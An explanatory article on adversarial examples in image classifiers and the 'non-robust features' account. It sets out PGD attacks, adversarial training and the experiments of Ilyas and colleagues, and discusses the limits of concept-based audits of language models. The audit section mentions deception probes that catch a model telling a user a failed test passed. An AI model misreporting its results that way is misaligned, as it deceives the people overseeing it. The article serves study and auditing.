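# Non-Robust Predictive Features and the Limits of Auditing AI with Human Concepts

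## What are adversarial examples, features and concept-based audits?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". A training procedure, not a programmer, derives its rules from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too faint for a person to notice could make an otherwise good classifier give a wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

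According to a later explanation, many of these changes work by reversing patterns that people cannot see but that do correlate with the correct label. If so, classifiers are accurate partly because they use these patterns. This matters for audits of other AI systems too. Developers and regulators now examine language models, the programs behind chatbots, for deception or racial bias, and these audits start from categories people already have.

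### How a classifier learns

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, three per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which use long chains of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to turn the list into a probability for each possible label. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, often millions of them, which start out at random values.

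Training sets the parameters. For each training picture a loss function measures how badly the network did. The usual one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as it nears zero. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each parameter the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The procedure moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of pictures, and goes on like this for many thousands of rounds. In symbols, it looks for parameters θ that achieve

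min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct label, L the loss, and E the average over the pictures the classifier will meet. Low loss stands in for what the developers want, which is accuracy: a high share of new pictures with the right label.

Researchers use the word feature for any function of the input that returns a number. Furriness is a feature if someone can write a function that measures it. The average brightness of the top left corner is also a feature, as is a weighted sum of all 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 colour image, even if the weights look like television static. The last stage of a typical network multiplies each feature from the earlier stages by a weight and adds the results into a score for each label. Training favours whichever features lower the loss, whether or not people use them to recognise a cat. A tail or a pair of ears may seem the obvious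 thing to look for, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that either one is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

### Changing a picture to change its label

Most introductions reprint a picture from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers raised or lowered the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Their classifier, a Google network called GoogLeNet, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the slides of the University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024). The two images look the same to a person. The pattern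 of changes looks like noise, but the researchers had calculated it from the network itself, and random noise of the same strength would rarely have had this effect.

To call a change small, we need a way to measure it. We write δ for the list of differences between the altered picture and the original.

- The L-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single number.
- The L2 norm of δ is the straight-line distance between the two pictures: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

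Raising each of 3,072 numbers by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. Researchers pick a norm and a limit, written ε (epsilon), and allow an attacker to make any change within that limit. Both norms only roughly measure whether a person would notice a change. For example, rotating a photograph slightly makes little difference to a viewer but is a large change by either norm. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L-infinity limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller measures of visual similarity to future work.

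The standard way to find a harmful change within the limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes gradients, as in training, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss. For an L-infinity limit, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the allowed distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in the picture. This shows, for each number, whether raising it or lowering it would hurt the network's answer.
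3. Move every number by a small fixed step, α, in the harmful direction.
4. Wherever a number has now strayed further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection. Numbers must also stay between 0 and 1, or the result would no longer be a picture.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds, commonly somewhere between a handful and a hundred.

Mathematically, one round is

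xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient from step 2 and Π is the projection. Suppose a number starts at 0.50, with α at 0.01 and ε at 0.03. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the number goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and then stays at 0.53, because each further step overshoots and the projection undoes it. The panda attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method, amounts to one single step of size ε.

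An attacker may want the model to give a particular wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), uses the example of a picture of a pig classified as "airliner". The attacker replaces the correct label with the target label when computing the loss, then changes the picture to lower that loss. With or without a target label, PGD is not guaranteed to find a successful attack. It may stop at a local optimum near its starting point when a better one exists elsewhere in the allowed region, so a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists.

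### Accuracy under attack, adversarial training and transfer

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each picture within the limit. A robust accuracy figure means little without the norm, the value of ε and the attack used. It is best read as an upper estimate, because the attack may have missed alterations that would fool the classifier. A network can have standard accuracy above 95% and robust accuracy close to zero.

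The lecture notes give a plain reason why this should not come as a surprise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over natural pictures, and PGD's carefully constructed pictures almost never turn up among those. The procedure never asked for robustness. Adversarial training does ask for it, by changing the goal to

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the maximum, is the attack, which looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is training as before, but on the altered pictures. In practice, each round draws a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each of them against the current network, and updates the parameters using the altered pictures with their original, correct labels. An attack of seven steps needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the network, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.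 If an allowed change can reverse what a feature indicates, the attack will reverse it, and a network that relies on that feature will have a high loss. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network away from such features, however well they predict the label on ordinary pictures.

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another model trained separately. Szegedy and colleagues noticed it from the start, between networks with different designs and even between networks trained on entirely different pictures. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can train a substitute to imitate its answers, make adversarial examples for the substitute, and send them to the original. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes this strategy as very often successful.

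### What most researchers believed before 2019

Until 2019 researchers mostly treated adversarial examples as flaws, and they looked for the cause in two places.

One proposed explanation was overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental details of its training pictures that do not hold for others. The strange answers a network gives to slightly altered pictures would then be quirks left over where the training data gave no guidance. The simplest version of this idea has trouble explaining transfer, since two networks trained on different pictures should have different quirks, and Szegedy and colleagues had already concluded that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one training set. Subtler versions survived, including a 2016 proposal by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, summarised by Ilyas and colleagues. It suggested that the boundary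 a network draws between two classes extends beyond the region where real pictures lie and can tilt until it runs very close to them. If so, better ways of preventing overfitting would solve the problem.

Another proposed explanation is the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, one for each number in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated it with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum, w · x, in which each number in the picture is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. An attacker can raise the score by moving each number by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. With 3,072 weights of size 1 and ε at 0.01, it rises by about 31. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.55. The attacker's effect grows in proportion to the number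 of dimensions, while the random effect grows only with its square root, so an attacker can achieve more with invisible changes to a larger picture. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them over short distances to be vulnerable in the same way.

Other theorists proved that, for certain idealised kinds of data, any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier could be robust on such data. Ilyas and colleagues objected that this cannot fully explain adversarial examples in real images, because adversarial training does produce reasonably robust classifiers.

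These accounts all assumed that the vulnerability had nothing to do with what made classifiers accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers of the day to a "Potemkin village" because they did well on natural pictures without having learned what really defines the categories. It therefore seemed reasonable to hope that the flaw could be repaired without reducing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues challenged the assumption in 2019 with experiments meant to show that the fragile patterns are part of what makes classifiers accurate. The causes are still debated, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the existing explanations as "attempts".

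### Language models and the search for a named concept

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. It processes the text in a series of layers, and for every word or fragment, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Image classifiers have activations too. Engineers don't assign meanings to the individual numbers, so anyone who wants to know what information a model has extracted from a text needs a way to interpret them.

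A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier fitted to the activations of one layer while the model itself stays unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. To build a probe for language, for instance, a researcher records the activation h for French and English sentences, then finds weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for French and negative for English. If the probe sorts new sentences correctly, the layer carries information about the language, though the model may not use that information. Alain and Bengio describe probes as a way to test whether each part of a model holds information about some factor, which the researcher chooses.

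A concept-based audit examines a model for reliance on concepts that people can name and worry about. Auditors can look in the training data, the model's behaviour or its activations, the three routes that *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes. Whichever route they take, they have to turn the concept into something they can detect.

Deception is hard to label because the word implies an intention, which is difficult to establish. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore narrowed the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false. Belief is not much easier to establish, so they trained on conversations that contain the evidence needed to label them. For example, if a tool has just reported that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed, the transcript alone is enough to label the answer false. The auditor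 gathers many such cases alongside truthful ones, fits a probe to the activations, picks a score above which to raise an alarm, and runs the probe on unlabelled conversations. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used linear probes on activations for the same purpose.

A probe of this kind learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may differ from the concept the auditor had in mind even when everyone agrees on the concept's name. For instance, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that if the true answer is also the answer the task calls for in every example, the data fit a probe for truth and a probe for the expected answer equally well.

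Auditors have an easier start with protected attributes such as race and sex, which the law in many places forbids employers to base decisions on, because they can test for their influence from outside the model. They give the model two résumés that are identical except for the name and compare its verdicts. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this method from a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent such résumés to real employers. These tests are in demand partly because New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

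An auditor with access to a model's activations can also look for a concept inside the model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged a model's activations over texts about one group, did the same for another group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and how far a new activation lies along it indicates which group the model associates with the text. They could then shift every activation to the midpoint between the groups along this direction, which left much less of that signal for the rest of the computation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds its probes for emotion concepts similarly, from invented stories whose characters feel an emotion the researchers specified in advance.

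In all of these cases, someone had to choose the concept before the search could begin. That is no obstacle when the model relies on things like truthfulness, sex or fear, for which people can write stories and label examples. But nobody would think to search for a weighted sum of pixels that looks like static. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as image classifiers rely on such features, no explanation of them can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Whether language models rely on anything comparable needs separate evidence. But suppose a hiring model ranked candidates by some regularity in their wording that no one had ever noticed. It might treat the two résumés with different names alike, and its scores might not change when the auditor neutralised the directions for race and sex. Those findings would be correct, but they would not reveal the regularity that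 decided who got the interview.

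## How can a feature predict the label and yet be reversed by an invisible change?

To argue that classifiers rely on fragile patterns, Ilyas and colleagues needed definitions that apply equally to a pair of ears and a weighted sum of pixels. They measured how well a feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures and on pictures that an attacker has altered.

### Usefulness with and without an attacker

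The definitions cover the simplest task, with two classes and a label y that is either +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues first rescale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. A feature f is then ρ-useful (the letter is rho) if, for some ρ above zero,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label and negative when it doesn't, so its average measures agreement. If the two classes are equally common, this average is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a feature that always equals the label and 0 for one unrelated to it. A feature that usually has the wrong sign is just as good, since −f is then useful.

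A feature is γ-robustly useful (gamma) if, for some γ above zero,

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here the attacker chooses the most damaging allowed change δ for each picture separately, and the feature must still agree with the label on average.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its average agreement with the label under attack is therefore negative, so the attacker has turned evidence for the right label into evidence for the wrong one. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded to a critic that the definitions are somewhat looser than the idea behind them.

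Ordinary training has no means of telling the two kinds of useful feature apart. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is the negative of its average agreement with the label. If the classes are equally common, b drops out and the loss becomes

−E[ y · ( b + Σ w · f(x) ) ] = −Σ w · E[ y · f(x) ]

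Each feature affects this sum only through its ordinary usefulness, and δ does not appear. If we cap the size of the weights (their L2 norm), the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to its feature's usefulness. A feature with usefulness 0.95 therefore gets more weight than one with 0.90, even if a tiny change to the picture would reverse the first feature. The cross-entropy loss that real networks use is more complicated, but it is also computed only on unaltered pictures.

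### A worked example

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task simple enough to work through by hand. We will use a version in which each input is a list of 101 numbers.

- The first number equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign the other 5%.
- Each of the remaining 100 comes independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label.

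The sign of any one of these 100 weak numbers matches the label only 61.8% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.87% of the time. Averaging leaves the mean at 0.3 and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√100 = 0.1, so the mean is now three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side.

The average has variance 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 over both classes, so its usefulness is 0.3 / √0.10 ≈ 0.949. The first number already has variance 1, and its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Ordinary training will therefore favor the average.

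An attacker who can move every number by up to 0.6 does the most damage by moving them all by 0.6 against the label. This changes the mean of each weak number from 0.3 times the label to −0.3 times the label, so the weak numbers look exactly as they would if the label were reversed. When the first number matches the label, its size shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but its sign stays the same.

| Feature | Usefulness | Accuracy | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy under attack |
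|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.90 | 95% | 0.30 | 95% |
| One weak number | 0.287 | 61.8% | −0.287 | 38.2% |
| Average of the 100 weak numbers | 0.949 | 99.87% | −0.949 | 0.13% |

A shift of 0.6 is smaller than the random variation in each weak number, but it is still visible. The shift can be much smaller when the evidence is spread across more numbers. With 10,000 weak numbers whose means are only 0.03 times the label, the average is again right 99.87% of the time, and a shift of 0.06 reduces that to 0.13%. The required shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, and a photograph has many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that random changes cancel across many dimensions while coordinated ones add up. Averaging makes the weak numbers useful for the same reason, because it cancels their noise and keeps their common signal.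 It also keeps the attacker's shift, which is coordinated across all the numbers.

It might seem that a cleverer classifier could combine the two sources and avoid the problem. The most accurate possible classifier for this task does combine them, and it is right 99.95% of the time. When the attacker moves only the weak numbers, its accuracy is about 0.6%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier of any kind escapes. If the first number agrees with the label with probability p, and a classifier errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, then its accuracy under this attack is at most

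e · p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, this bound is 19e, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the first number and the weak numbers disagree. In ordinary data, if the first number is +1 and the weak numbers point to −1, the first number is usually wrong, as it is on 5% of inputs. A classifier has to follow the weak numbers in such cases to exceed 95% accuracy. But the attacker creates the same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the first number is right. The classifier can therefore lose 95 / 5 = 19 times as much accuracy under attack as it gains by following the weak numbers on ordinary data.

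Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak numbers. Tsipras and colleagues showed this for a standard type of linear classifier, under a condition slightly stricter than our example meets (with 100 weak numbers, the means must be at least 0.4). Putting weight w on a weak number adds 0.4w on average to the score for the correct label, but an attacker with a limit of 0.8 can subtract 0.8w, so the best weight is zero. The resulting classifier uses only the first number and is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Ordinary training on the same data gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one.

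The same pattern appears in real data, in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. After ordinary training, the classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label. After adversarial training, it ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold determined by the size of the attack. Ordinary training on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

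### Distance in the data and distance for the attacker

The worked example was built to have one strong feature and many weak ones. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a more general task in which the two classes are bell-shaped clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread, described by a matrix Σ. When the coordinates vary independently, Σ amounts to a list of their variances.

The natural measure of distance for such data is the Mahalanobis distance. It divides the difference in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, then takes the root of the sum of squares, so a step counts as long if the data rarely vary by that much. The attacker's limit uses the plain L2 norm, which treats every direction alike. Suppose one coordinate has variance 1 and another 0.01. A step of 0.06 is 0.06 standard deviations along the first and 0.6 along the second. Both steps use up the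 same amount of the attacker's limit, but the second changes the evidence ten times as much.

Ilyas and colleagues proved that this mismatch determines how vulnerable the ordinary classifier is. They gave the attacker a price C for distance in place of a fixed limit. The loss that the attack adds is then, for d coordinates with variances s,

Σ ( C·s / (C·s − 1) )² − d

For a given total variance, the extra loss an adversary causes is smallest when all the variances are equal, in which case the two measures of distance differ only by a constant factor. With C = 4 and two coordinates, the extra loss is about 1.6 when both variances are 1, and about 35 when they are 1.7 and 0.3, which have the same total.

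Adversarial training blends the two measures. It finds the same centres as ordinary training, but in place of the true spread Σ it learns

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the matrix that treats all directions alike and λ shrinks as the attacker grows stronger. With no attacker, λ is infinite and the formula returns Σ. With λ at 100, which corresponds to an attacker who can move inputs by about 0.06, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.02 and 0.026. The classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so its reliance on the quiet coordinate falls by a factor of 2.6 and its reliance on the noisy one hardly changes. The result holds for attackers up to a certain strength, in a slightly relaxed version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows.

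A third theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which a change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. When Tsipras and colleagues displayed gradients as pictures, those of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other things a person would notice. In the two-cloud model, the theorem shows that adversarial training turns the gradient closer to the line between the two centres when the centres are in the least favourable position. With the variances above, the worst angle between the gradient and that line falls from about 79 degrees to about 72. The gain is modest and the model contains no pictures, so the theorem offers a possible mechanism for what Tsipras and colleagues saw but does not establish that it operates in deep networks.

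### The human part of the definition

The definitions don't mention people, but they depend on a set of allowed changes, which researchers choose because they want a classifier to ignore whatever a person would ignore. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon".

In the worked example, which feature is robust depends on the changes the attacker may make. Suppose the attacker may move the whole list of 101 numbers by an L2 distance of 2, instead of moving each number by 0.6. If the attacker applies the whole change to the first number, its sign flips every time and its accuracy falls to zero. If the attacker spreads the change over the 100 weak numbers, their average shifts by only 0.2 and still has a usefulness of 0.32 and an accuracy of 84%. The first number is now the non-robust feature and the average is the robust one, even though the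 data are the same.

A classifier that uses non-robust features may therefore have made no mistake by the standard it was trained on. Tsipras and colleagues observe that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, and suggest that this may be because people ignore brittle but informative features. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want robust classifiers must build human preferences into training, because greater accuracy will not supply those preferences. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the usual limits on pixel changes cover only a tiny part of what a classifier should withstand, and say that any other useful features that people cannot understand would strengthen their case.

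### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

In practice, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, accuracy was 92.2% on unaltered images and 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Adversarial training against that attacker raised accuracy under attack to 41.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79.6%. When the limit was 2/255, adversarial training gave 69.9% accuracy under attack and 89.6% on unaltered images.

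Their theorem does not show that accuracy and robustness always conflict, since it needs p to be below 1. If the first number always equalled the label, the bound would no longer apply, and a classifier that used only that number would be perfectly accurate with or without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues give a similar example, in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and ordinary training finds one that is not robust. Adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because it forces the classifier to ignore a predictive feature that it does not need. So non-robust features can make a classifier vulnerable even when accuracy does not depend on them. Whether giving them up lowers accuracy depends on how accurate a classifier can be using robust features alone.

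Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that robust features are enough to classify pictures accurately. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. In three other datasets, the smallest gap was about 3, 7 and 36 times each dataset's usual limit, excluding a handful of duplicated or noisy pictures in two of them. They proved that if classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic".

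The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker support than they look, because high-dimensional samples are nearly always far apart. In the worked example, the chance that two inputs with opposite labels lie within 1.2 of each other in all 101 numbers is below 10⁻²⁴. A sample of 50,000 would therefore pass the separation test for an attack of size 0.6, although no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on that task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular pictures, not the distribution they came from.

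Their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On new pictures the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network could be both accurate and robust on pictures it had seen, but it generalized poorly to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to poor generalization, and stresses the amount of training data. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training pictures, and that the loss appeared as they added more. If a shortage of data were the whole explanation, the loss should have shrunk.

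Flexible classifiers may also lose less accuracy when trained to be robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, let a two-class classifier draw any boundary and studied how far adversarial training moves it from the most accurate one. The distance is at most proportional to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. They contrast this with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers, though it covers every classifier. Both results can hold because a boundary that moves only a little can still cross a region full of inputs when ε is as large as the gap between the classes. For images described by 3,072 numbers and an ε of 0.1, the new guarantee requires a number of samples that has more than 4,000 digits.

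## How do we know that image classifiers use features people cannot see?

We cannot determine from definitions alone which features a real classifier uses, because nobody can list every function of 3,072 numbers and measure how well each one agrees with the label. Ilyas and colleagues instead altered the training pictures so that only certain features could predict the label, trained a new classifier on them in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. If the new classifier beats chance, the features left in the training set must also predict the label in ordinary pictures.

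The experiments used two image collections. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing scores 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 categories of photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Random guessing scores about 11% there, but 118 of the 203 categories are dog breeds, so a classifier that always answers "dog" scores 58% if every category has the same number of test pictures. CIFAR-10 therefore gives the clearer evidence.

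### A training set stripped of fragile features

The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network design, on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who could move each picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.5. The numbers in its penultimate layer, written g(x), are the features that the last layer weighs and adds up to choose a label. For each training picture x with label y, they built a substitute as follows.

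1. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its label, as the starting point.
2. Compute the penultimate activations of both pictures and the distance between them, ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖, where xᵣ is the picture under construction.
3. Change the pixels of xᵣ by a small step in the direction that shrinks this distance, keeping every number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for 1,000 steps, then store xᵣ with the label y.

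Suppose x shows a frog and the starting picture shows a truck. The finished picture has nearly the same penultimate activations as the frog, and to a person it looks related to a frog too. Features that the robust classifier ignores should keep the values they had in the truck picture. Since the researchers picked the truck at random, those values have no connection with the label "frog". In symbols, the aim is

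E_new[ y · f(x) ] = E_original[ y · f(x) ] if the robust classifier uses f, and 0 if it does not.

The procedure only approximates this, because it assumes that gradient descent leaves alone every feature it is not aiming at.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 instead of the robust one. When this version starts from the truck image and changes it to match the frog's activations, the result still looks like a truck but is labelled "frog". Most images in this control set look mislabelled to a person.

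They then trained new classifiers on each set without adversarial training. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 test pictures and on the same pictures after attacks of two sizes.

| Training method and pictures | No attack | L2 attack of 0.25 | L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
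| Ordinary, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, networks trained on the original pictures had 4.5% accuracy under the smaller attack, and networks trained on the robustified pictures had 48.2%. Only the training pictures differed, so they must account for the added robustness. A weak attack could also have produced the higher figure, so Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second kind of attack. Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude only that no ingredient of ordinary training, such as the ResNet design or the way the procedure updates parameters, makes a network vulnerable whatever the data, because networks with all of these ingredients were fairly robust when trained on the robustified pictures.

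A classifier trained on the robustified set is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of this gap to generalization. Under the smaller attack, the new classifier was right on 77% of the robustified training pictures, 62% of the robustified test pictures, and 48% of the ordinary test pictures.

The gap between networks trained on the robustified set and adversarially trained ones widens with stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rebuilt the set and got 84.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures, close to the original result. When an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 3/255, accuracy fell to 42.2%, against 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. The 8/255 attack is much larger than those in the table, since changing all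 3,072 values by that amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, seven times 0.25.

Crawford and colleagues think that ordinary training still finds fragile features in the robustified pictures. To check, they used the activations of the classifier trained on those pictures to build another set by the same procedure. As in the control set, the new pictures looked like the pictures they started from, not like the classes they were labelled with. If they are right, the robustified set makes fragile features less useful but does not remove them. It is still good evidence that the data affect robustness, but it does not give developers a way to clean a dataset once and then train on it safely.

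The control set gave the more surprising result, because a classifier trained on pictures that mostly looked mislabelled still got 87.7% of ordinary test pictures right. But the procedure doesn't limit how much a picture may change, so the truck picture could have kept some visible trace of the frog. Ilyas and colleagues ruled this out by fixing a limit in advance.

### Random labels and invisible changes

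To build their next training set, the researchers again started with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. For each training picture, they picked a target class t at random. They ran PGD for 100 steps to make the classifier output t, keeping the picture within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original, and stored the altered picture with the label t. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 0.5 changes each color value by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. For the larger Restricted ImageNet pictures, the limit was 3.

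To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. About a tenth of the dogs are labeled "dog" by chance, and about a tenth have each of the other nine labels. Nothing visible in a picture helps to predict its label.

A new classifier trained on this set nevertheless labelled 63.3% of untouched CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. On Restricted ImageNet it managed 87.9%.

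The new classifier did far better than guessing on untouched pictures, so PGD must have changed features that predict the class of ordinary pictures. The original classifier relied on those features too, because changing them changed its answer. Engstrom and colleagues explain the inference by considering the alternative. Suppose the original classifier was easy to fool because it gave a large weight to an accident of its training pictures, a feature unrelated to the class of any new picture. PGD would then reach the target "cat" by raising that feature, and the new classifier would learn that a high value means "cat". It would then do no better than guessing on untouched pictures.

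The new classifier is unlikely to be reconstructing the original network from parameters encoded in the altered pictures, because the researchers got the same results for the robustified and control sets when the new network had a different design. Engstrom and colleagues do claim that the new classifier acquires the original's features. The transfer works only because those features also predict the labels of real pictures.

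Eric Wallace, then at the Allen Institute for AI, showed in a published comment that a classifier can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, such as another model's mistakes. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse in a field "frog", and a new model trained on such errors can learn the association and classify some real frogs correctly. In that case, something visible explains the label. The random-target set rules out that explanation because the researchers chose each label before altering the picture and without looking at its content.

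### Labels that contradict everything visible

A classifier trained on the random-target set might still learn from robust features, because a small change can push a robust feature slightly towards the target without reversing it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can move by 0.1. When labels are random, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages 0 before the attack. Afterwards it averages 0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". The feature now agrees weakly with the label, so a classifier could learn to use it in the right direction. Researchers call this robust feature leakage.

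To block it, Ilyas and colleagues made another set in which every picture has the label of the class after its true one, with the last class wrapping round to the first. In the usual order of CIFAR-10, airplanes are labeled "automobile", dogs "frog", and trucks "airplane". PGD again changes each picture, within the same limit, until the original classifier gives the new label.

In the two-class example, cats now have the label "dog", and the attack can lower their robust feature only from 1 to 0.9. Dogs have the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. The robust feature is strongly correlated with the wrong label, so a classifier that learns from it will classify unmodified cats as dogs.

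A network trained on the shifted set can therefore get a low training loss by following either of two rules. It can learn from what people see, for example that pictures of airplanes are labeled "automobile", or it can learn from the fragile, non-robust patterns that PGD added. On untouched pictures the visible rule gives the wrong answer every time, so robust features can only lower the score, and any accuracy above chance has to come from non-robust ones.

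The new classifier got 43.7% of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures right and 64.4% of Restricted ImageNet pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 11% |

Always answering "dog" would score 58% on Restricted ImageNet, only a little below the classifier's figure. The classifier could not have learned to do this from its training labels, because the label "dog" was given to pictures from only one other class, which made up no more than about a tenth of the total. But a classifier that recognised dogs and little else could still reach this score, so the result is weaker evidence about the other eight classes than the CIFAR-10 figure is.

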